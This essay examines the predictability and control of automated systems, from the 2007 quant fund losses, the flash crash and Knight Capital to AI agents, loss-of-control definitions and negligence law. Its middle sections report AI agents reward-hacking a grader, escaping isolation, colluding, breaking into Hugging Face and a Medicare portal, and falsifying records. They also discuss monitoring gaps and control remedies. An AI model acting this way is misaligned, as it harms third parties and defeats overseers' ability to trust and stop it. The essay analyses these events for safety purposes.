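In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses. The press reported that funds had lost between 5 and 30 per cent so far that month. These funds bought shares that their models ranked highly and sold short those ranked poorly, which means they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The bought and shorted shares were meant to balance, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect. Yet the funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the overall market moved relatively little.

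Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the bank had seen 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. A fall of that size would cost the $100 million portfolio $25 million in one day. Its probability under a normal distribution is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, so it is much more likely that the assumed distribution was wrong. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) concludes that either extreme returns are far more common than a normal distribution allows, or volatility sometimes jumps.

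"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" suggests that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgage debt. Selling the shares it held lowered their prices, and buying back the shares it had sold short raised theirs. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money and cut their own positions to reduce risk, which moved prices further.

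Many funds can lose money at once even if their models are not bad at choosing shares. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even ones. If one large fund suddenly reversed its trades, all the others would lose money, although the numbers are unrelated to the companies' prospects. A fund in this situation might know exactly what it holds and still misjudge its exposure, because it does not know how many other funds hold the same positions.

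Loss limits made matters worse for many funds. Prices began to reverse sharply on Friday 10 August, and funds that had cut their positions earlier in the week missed part of the recovery. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulated five common strategies and found that by the close on Monday, all five portfolios were within 2 per cent of their value on the morning of 8 August.

The funds still had reason to obey their limits, because they could not know that prices would recover on Friday, and many had borrowed heavily. Khandani and Lo calculate that one strategy with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital would have lost about 31 per cent on 8 and 9 August. A lender might have forced a fund using that strategy to sell before the recovery, even if its managers wanted to wait.

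In the follow-up, Khandani and Lo also estimated how far trades moved prices. A $5,000 trade on 26 July moved them about as much as a $353,000 trade on 2 July. The exact figures depend on the formula used, but the comparison suggests that selling had become much more expensive before the worst losses began. Khandani and Lo also think that some firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew from the market starting on 8 August.

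Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records and describe both studies as tentative. If they are right, each fund could still control its own trades but had less control over its losses, because selling reduced the value of its remaining holdings. The funds would have been safer if all of them had borrowed less. But as Khandani and Lo point out, any fund could then have earned more than its rivals by borrowing more, so an agreement to borrow less would be unlikely to last.

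### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was designed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, according to the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*.

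Anyone who knew this rule could have calculated the program's next sales from the market's volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell about 9,000 in the next. But heavy volume does not always mean there are many willing buyers. If traders are passing the same contracts back and forth, the rule makes the program sell faster even though the market is no better able to absorb its sales.

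The program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as prices fell. At 2:45:28, it still had about 40,000 to sell, but the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could only submit, change or cancel orders. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini had returned almost to its earlier level by 3:08. The exchange's safeguard detected that waiting orders were about to push the price outside a set range. Like the F-16's collision avoidance system, it worked without a forecast.

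Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to study high-frequency traders, which buy and sell rapidly and keep few contracts for long. During the crash, these traders' holdings followed price changes much as they had on the previous three days, so an observer could have predicted this part of their behaviour fairly well. That predictability did not prevent the crash. The combined net holdings of these firms and slower traders with a similar role never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale of 75,000.

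Some shares and funds still had few buyers after the five-second pause, and many savers had placed orders to sell automatically if the price fell to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. A saver with an automatic sell order might have sold a $40 share for $10, minutes before its price recovered.

PLANSPONSOR reports that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. This helped only those whose trades met the exchanges' test for cancellation, so someone who sold at half the earlier price could still have a large loss.

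### Knight Capital in August 2012

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how it happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Engineers had written new code for the router that reused a software switch. The switch had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers.

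When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

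Nobody at Knight foresaw this, but the software followed fixed rules, and someone who compared the eight servers could have predicted the fault. Knight also had a warning from about 8:01 that morning, when its systems began sending staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as trading began, so the main problem from then on was controlling it. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display limits or sound alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

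Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well and worsened the error they were trying to correct. Disconnecting the router would have had a much more predictable effect, and it would not have required anyone to find the fault first.

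Shutting down the trading system would not have closed the positions Knight had already taken by buying shares or selling them short. For 37 of the stocks, the price had moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. To close its positions, Knight had to trade again at whatever prices others would accept.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule. The trading loss was far larger and gave brokers a much stronger reason than the penalty did to check their routers.

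### Tyndaris and AI trading agents

Knight's router only carried out orders, but in 2017 the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan let K1, an AI system run by the investment firm Tyndaris, make the investment decisions as well. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that K1 read news and social media to predict US stock futures, then sent instructions to a broker. Li's account had $2.5 billion to trade with, most of it borrowed.

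K1 lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018, when an automatic order to limit losses closed its position. Li's company had trading suspended and claimed about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and claimed $3 million in unpaid fees. The parties reportedly settled, so no court ruled on the claims.

Li's company could stop K1, so a better kill switch would not have resolved the dispute, which was mainly about whether Tyndaris had given a misleading forecast of K1's results. The automatic order controlled the size of the position but could not undo the loss. A smaller account would have reduced the loss whatever K1 could do.

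In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. After about two and a half weeks, the best had gained roughly 22 per cent and the worst had lost more than 60 per cent. Each model had only one run, so the results cannot separate skill from luck. The small stakes limited how much Nof1 could lose.

Limits on each trading program do not control what several programs do together. In simulations published in 2025, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that programs that learned by trial and error could end up trading less aggressively against each other. This raised their profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they did not communicate. Checking the size or price of each order would not detect this, because every order could look normal.

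The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. This resembles Khandani and Lo's explanation of August 2007, when funds already struggled to know how many others held the same shares. If many automated advisers used the same model, they could all try to sell at once, even with each staying within its customers' mandates.

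FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority users meant to give them, and reason in ways that are hard to trace. A broker's checks under Rule 15c3-5 would still limit an agent that exceeded its authority, if the agent traded through that broker and in products the rule covers.

### Dhar's map

Investing is much harder to predict than driving, but a typical mistake does less harm. *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) maps decisions by their predictability and the harm each error does, in money or otherwise. It defines predictability as how much better than chance today's best systems perform.

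Dhar maps decisions by their predictability and cost per error. He places long-term investing close to a coin toss and high-frequency trading slightly further towards the predictable end. Driverless cars are near that end because people understand the physics of their environment well, and the NYU Center for Data Science calls them a "sure thing" in its account of the map. A rising line, the automation frontier, separates decisions suitable for machines from those that people should keep, so decisions with a higher cost per error must be more predictable to be automated. High-frequency trading falls on the machines' side despite its low predictability because each error costs little.

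The map explains why a saver might accept a program that is right about the market only slightly more than half the time, while nobody would accept a car that stopped at red lights only that often. Dhar also recognises that even a predictable machine may behave unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation, as Cruise's robotaxi later did.

An average rate of success can be misleading. Khandani and Lo compare two gambles. One pays either $75,000 or $25,000 with equal probability. The other pays $100,000 with a probability of 98 per cent and otherwise loses $1 million. The second gamble's result is easier to predict and its average payment is higher, at $78,000 against $50,000. But a saver with only $500,000 should probably choose the first, which cannot lose money.

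Dhar's map also leaves out whether anyone can intervene. The $100 million portfolio would occupy the same place on the map whether it takes one day or 25 to sell, because its predictability and daily risk are the same. Yet the standard deviation of the result during the exit is three times as large in the slower case. A car that can brake immediately and one that must wait for remote staff could also share a place on the map if they made the same driving decisions equally well.

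The map also doesn't show separately whether people can reverse the harm. Exchanges could cancel some of the flash crash trades, but nobody could undo the death in Tempe. Dhar could reasonably reply that a reversible mistake has a lower cost per error, but that cost then depends on who is watching and how quickly they can act, as well as on the decision itself.

Knight's loss, divided among 4 million trades, comes to about $115 per trade, which would look like a cheap error on the map. At the average rate, an automatic stop after one second would have limited the loss to about $170,000 over about 1,500 trades.

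## General-purpose AI agents working unsupervised

A general-purpose AI agent is a program that uses a language model to make its own plans, then carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It can write new software, log in to other companies' systems and start other agents, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. By contrast, a trading program can only place orders, and a self-driving car can only steer, speed up and brake.

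Unpredictability and loss of control are easy to confuse because an agent's unexpected step may also remove a means of stopping it. Suppose a saver asks an agent to reduce the fees on a portfolio and goes to bed. By morning the agent has moved the account to a cheaper broker, and the saver's emergency instruction to sell, set up with the old broker, no longer works. The move has both surprised the saver and taken away some of their control. If the agent had switched to a cheaper fund instead, the saver would have been just as surprised but could still have sold. If it had announced the move the evening before, the saver would have foreseen it but might still have lost the emergency instruction.

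A long unsupervised run adds to the confusion because the saver learns of the surprise and the loss of control at the same time, hours after either happened.

### Definitions of AI loss of control

Most official definitions of AI loss of control do not mention prediction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers, reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is Scherer's general loss of control with the added condition that it is hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold, referring to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last.

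Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, show how definitions of loss of control differ, using the case of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. The EU code would cover this case, but the International AI Safety Report would not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control, which they call deviation, bounded and strict. They also quote the broadest definition, from a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

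| Definition | What has gone wrong | Can people recover? | Mentions prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International AI Safety Report** | AI operates outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | No |
| **EU code of practice** | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not specified | No |
| **Apollo: deviation** | Some harm or inconvenience | Fairly easily | No |
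| **Apollo: bounded** | Great damage or suffering | Yes, perhaps at great cost | No |
| **Apollo: strict** | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | No | No |
| **US Senate bill** | AI breaks its rules, exceeds its intended scope, resists shutdown, or is harmfully unpredictable | Not specified | Yes |

The Senate bill counts an AI system as out of control if it "behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". An agent could meet this description even if one command would have stopped it. The EU code involves prediction less directly. Control requires people to predict roughly how a model will respond to their instructions, because otherwise they could not direct it reliably.

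Stix and colleagues set their boundaries by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They classify a deviation as a bounded loss of control once the damage reaches about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. Under this threshold, Knight Capital's $460 million loss would have been only a deviation if an AI agent had caused it.

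Stix and colleagues' chart has separate axes for how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they use the same cost estimate for both. An agent that did little damage would score low on both axes, even if nobody could switch it off. The chart therefore measures harm better than it measures loss of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure and invite others to refine it.

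### The Hot Mess study

An agent may do harm because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it makes erratic mistakes that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is of each kind. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its total error that comes from variance.

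For example, suppose the right number of shares to sell is 100, and three agents each receive the same request many times.

| Agent's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

In multiple-choice tests, a model gives each option a probability, so the study uses a different version of the same split:

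E[*CE*(*y*, *f*)] = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[*D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

Here *y* is the correct answer, *f* is the set of probabilities from one run, and *f̄* is their geometric average over many runs, scaled to add up to 1. *CE*, the cross-entropy, is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Two other formulas, including one based on the Brier score, gave similar results.

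Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and generally ran it at least 30 times on every question, with a new random seed each time. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, on these tasks:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
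- SWE-bench, in which agents repair faults in real software and automatic tests check the repairs
- questions about how the model would act in situations that matter for safety, such as its own disconnection

They also trained their own small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface.

On all these tasks, models behaved less consistently when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which might have explained the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate. By contrast, instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

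Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the questions, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In the small imitation models, increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

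Averaging o4-mini's answers over *E* runs reduced the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size but left the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent a payment cannot average it with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, future agents will be hard to predict, but not necessarily hard to stop. Variance measures how erratic a model is, and nobody in the experiments tried to stop or redirect one. An agent that gives a different wrong answer every time may still stop when its owner tells it to.

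Conversely, if an agent always sells 20 shares too many, its error has no variance, and its owner can predict it after a few runs. If the agent also ignores corrections, the owner can predict the error but not prevent it, like the passenger who could calculate the runaway car's speed but not reduce it. Consistency may even make an agent with a wrong goal harder to stop, because it will look for a way around each obstacle, where an erratic agent would lose track of its task.

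The conclusion is open to several objections. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes less erratic. If a larger model cuts bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

A more serious objection is that the experiments used tasks with clear targets. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives of the models they tested fitted these tasks well. They worry that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink. The experiments did not test this situation, which is the one in which people most fear a capable agent.

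Actions that serve the same aim can also look inconsistent to an observer who records only the actions. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI took very different steps towards the same pass mark.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

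| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| **26 May** | Agents reach the internet, and at about this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| **27 June** | A security tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| **5 July** | Staff take the software store offline after the agents' activity has crashed it |
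| **7 July** | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| **8 July** | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| **19–20 July** | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the test and to connect its agents with the break-in |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the events for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

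OpenAI had not foreseen that separate agents would find one another and cooperate. The investigators were also surprised by the agents' motive, which was mainly to search Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the automatic grader. Ajeya Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). But they had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

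Someone could nevertheless have foreseen that the agents would try to cheat. AI developers have known for years about reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score by unintended means. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Complex forms of cheating had also become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and the training had then rewarded them. An engineer with this information might have predicted that agents given impossible tasks would look for a way round them, without predicting the specific methods they used.

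Much of the activity also went unnoticed. OpenAI had tools that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on this test. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August, after the event, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An earlier version might have done worse.

OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, including on 27 June, when staff considered it. It could still switch the agents off, although it could no longer keep them out of other people's systems. It did not start shutting them down until about six days after the main break-in had ended. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the main model's family, but it found one more version running on 29 July. Hugging Face could not switch the agents off, but it could cancel the stolen passwords,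 and had already replaced two of them before OpenAI contacted it.

Agents could become harder to shut down in two ways. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which might have allowed a more capable agent to interfere with attempts to stop it. Wijk and colleagues also found that, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made small false entries. People who rely on such records may decide not to intervene when they should.

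This was probably a loss of control under the EU code's wording, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. It does not count as one under the International AI Safety Report's wording, because OpenAI regained control without unacceptable losses. It looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem and only later as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI's remedies address both. The company is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which should make their behaviour easier to foresee. After a severe alarm, staff must now also pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas on 27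 June the test continued because they judged that it could.

### The Medicare portal and other incidents

OpenAI then searched its older records and found more cases. Officials said that in June an agent working on a health research task had reached public and non-public data on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The portal was one of four Australian government systems the model reached.

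Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent accessed the portal on 18 June and that OpenAI discovered this in mid-August. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, the company emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency, Services Australia. Staff there read the email the next day and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

Nobody tried to stop this agent, because nobody who could have stopped it knew what it was doing. The case is strong evidence of poor supervision, but it does not show whether the agent would have obeyed an order to stop. The late notice also reduced the Australian government's own control, because the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about. OpenAI has said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

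Other reports describe a similar pattern of late discovery:

- OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).
- By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations, as *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports. Some cases involved "agent spam", meaning unwanted material that agents had posted on other people's websites.
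- In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and had taken months to discover or disclose them, writes Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

Organisations other than OpenAI have also been affected. Techdirt describes a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented several human identities and used them to persuade a real volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project. The institute first noticed a problem when the agent got round a network restriction. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the causes of the worst.

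These reports do not show how often agents misbehave, because they cover only the cases somebody found and omit the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that does not.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports often described these agents as having gone "rogue". Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, objects that the word treats software as a person and so obscures more important issues. The objection has some force, because "rogue" suggests a decision to betray an employer and draws attention away from OpenAI's own choices. The agents were pursuing a score that OpenAI had set, on tasks that were often impossible, and OpenAI had chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards and without its best monitoring.

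The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations, treats the same events as a warning in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It calls them one of the clearest real examples of a possible route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. It notes that no human directed the individual steps. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but says that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. According to Rudaw, the panel had found in an earlier report that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and had said that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

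The two readings are compatible because Moody objects to a metaphor that the panel's argument does not depend on. Describing an agent as having a goal can still be useful, whether or not it has a mind. Someone who assumed that the ExploitGym agents were trying to pass would have expected them to look for weaknesses in the grader, which someone who thought of them only as text generators might not have expected.

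However, the word is misleading about the remedy, because people who picture a rebellion may concentrate on making agents obedient. OpenAI also needed to remove impossible tasks, run the monitors it already had, and act on the June alarm.

### When the goal is foreseeable and the means are not

In the catastrophic case, people can foresee the goal of an agent far more capable than today's, but not how it will pursue that goal. A weak chess player can similarly expect a strong engine to win without predicting its moves, but the agent could do much more than move pieces. Hägele and colleagues describe the worry that a superhuman agent with the wrong goal might seize power as a step towards it. Some of its unforeseen actions would then target the people and machines that could stop it. If the harm were permanent, correcting the agent afterwards would not undo it.

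Stix and colleagues argue that society will very probably face the threat of losing control of AI systems eventually. They expect economic and military competition to give these systems ever more access to important infrastructure, until some have enough that a wrong goal or a malfunction could cause a loss of control. Even if researchers solved the problem of wrong goals, nobody could guarantee that a malfunction would never happen.

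This argument depends on how the danger changes over time. If the chance of a catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent and safety work halved it every year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be less than 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability, but they recommend permanent precautions, such as monitoring and emergency plans, which could keep the yearly chance falling.

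The events of July 2026 support some of the fear. Training had reinforced cheating. Agents that could not have succeeded alone pooled their discoveries, and the attack that followed used flaws that the software's makers did not know about. OpenAI caught the agents partly because they crashed a server and set off alarms. The UN panel warns that greater capability can help a misaligned system conceal its actions, so a more capable agent might leave fewer signs.

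The same events also give reasons to doubt that such agents could cause a catastrophe. The agents got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Hundreds of them worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist, which fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that long chains of action tend to become incoherent. When OpenAI finally investigated the 19 July alarm, it stopped the test within about a day. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, including people expecting an attack.

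OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software in its customers' version. But a company that runs a hundred times as many agents would still see about as many incidents.

There is therefore stronger evidence that capable agents will find unforeseen ways to reach their goals than that people will be unable to stop them. Experts disagree widely about whether people will be able to stop them. Some expect that AI will never have the abilities needed to escape human control or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, while others consider human extinction a realistic possibility.

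People can prepare without settling that disagreement, because some limits work whatever means an agent chooses. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the tools and permissions its task requires. An agent without access to money, for example, cannot spend any. But these limits are often software, and agents can find a way through them, as they did with OpenAI's barrier to the internet.

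Using several barriers helps only if they fail separately. If each of three barriers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. If one stolen administrator password opens all three, they will fail together once in a hundred times. For the same reason, OpenAI now wants overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. At least one control should be out of the software's reach, such as a power switch in a locked room, with someone on duty instructed to use it when in doubt.

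## How the law treats what was unforeseeable and what was uncontrolled

When an unsupervised machine injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays. In a negligence case, the decision depends partly on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm. Under other rules, it depends on who controlled the machine or was responsible for controlling it. The same injury can therefore lead to different verdicts depending on which rule the court applies.

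### Where foreseeability enters a negligence case

In the United States, an injured person who sues for negligence generally has to establish five things:

1. The defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. The breach was a factual cause of the harm, which would not have happened without it.
4. The breach was also a proximate cause, meaning that its link to the harm is close enough for liability to be fair.
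5. They suffered an injury.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Cecil Abungu (2026) explains that foreseeability matters for duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the other two.

An injured person can prove a breach without showing that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu gives Jonathan Cardi's example of two equally drunk friends who drive home separately. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same foreseeable dangers.

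Proximate cause requires the injury to be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, but courts have sometimes been generous in finding harm foreseeable. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

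American courts disagree most about duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Justice Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have foreseen harm to her. Justice Andrews dissented, arguing that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause. Oregon courts now effectively presume foreseeability when they consider duty, while New York judges first look closely at the facts of each case, so they may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

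### Learning as a superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later event that frees a careless person from liability for harm they helped to cause. For example, if a builder leaves a ladder against a house and an arsonist climbs it to start a fire, a court might hold only the arsonist liable.

Scherer worries that courts could treat a learning machine's experience after release in the same way, because its designer can neither predict nor control that experience. If a court found the experience so unforeseeable that blaming the designer would be unfair, the victim might be unable to recover money from anyone.

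The best argument against this result is Scherer's own point that designers want unexpected behaviour, even if they did not intend the particular act that hurt someone. Unlike the arson in the builder's case, learning from experience is part of how the machine is supposed to work.

### Abungu's reply

Abungu argues that a machine's opacity and unpredictability result from its developers' choices. Engineers designing a coffee machine specify that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but ignore where the beans come from. Abungu, following Andrew Selbst and colleagues, calls this an abstraction choice. Developers make a similar choice when they specify what a large neural network should achieve and let training determine how it does so. They could use a simpler model that people can follow, such as a short decision tree, but usually prefer the network because it is more accurate.

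Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they built in. In personal injury cases, courts should find a duty if the harm falls into the broad category of injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital lets an agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. In a state that examines duty closely, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular error, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's proposal, a jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

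The argument is strong for some causes of unpredictability, such as a carmaker's decision to let its cars keep learning after sale. It is weaker where surprises come from outside the machine, as when two companies' trading programs interact. A developer may also have chosen an opaque model because it crashes less often than one that people can follow. The more predictable model would then have been less safe, so it seems wrong to hold the choice itself against the developer.

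The proposal also addresses Scherer's worry only in part. Abungu would change only the test for duty, since juries already treat both sides fairly on the other questions. Superseding causes fall under causation, so a developer could still argue to the jury that the machine's later experience broke the chain of causation. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the saver whose program bought copper.

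### The case for a stricter test

Two other legal scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, object to removing foreseeability from the test for duty. According to Abungu, they argue that it is unfair to require people to prevent harms they could not have foreseen. They also argue that such liability is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against a danger they cannot anticipate.

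Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter for breach and proximate cause, and that a developer who does not know what will go wrong can still take general precautions, such as using a more transparent model. The second reply is persuasive because, as in the earlier example of the narrow bridge, engineers can keep a car away from the barriers without predicting its steering, and a legal duty could encourage them to do so. But the objection still applies to harms that no general precaution would have prevented.

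Esper and Keating's wider view partly supports Abungu, because they also criticise judges who make duty depend too heavily on the details of a case. They think rules about duty should be general enough to guide other people in similar situations. But Abungu's categories are so general that almost any injury by an agent would fit one of them, which in practice would nearly remove foreseeability from the test for duty.

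### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane puts more weight on who has the information. Developers could find out how their machines fail but have little incentive to look, so Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that developers should not use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough tests, ideally run by independent examiners.

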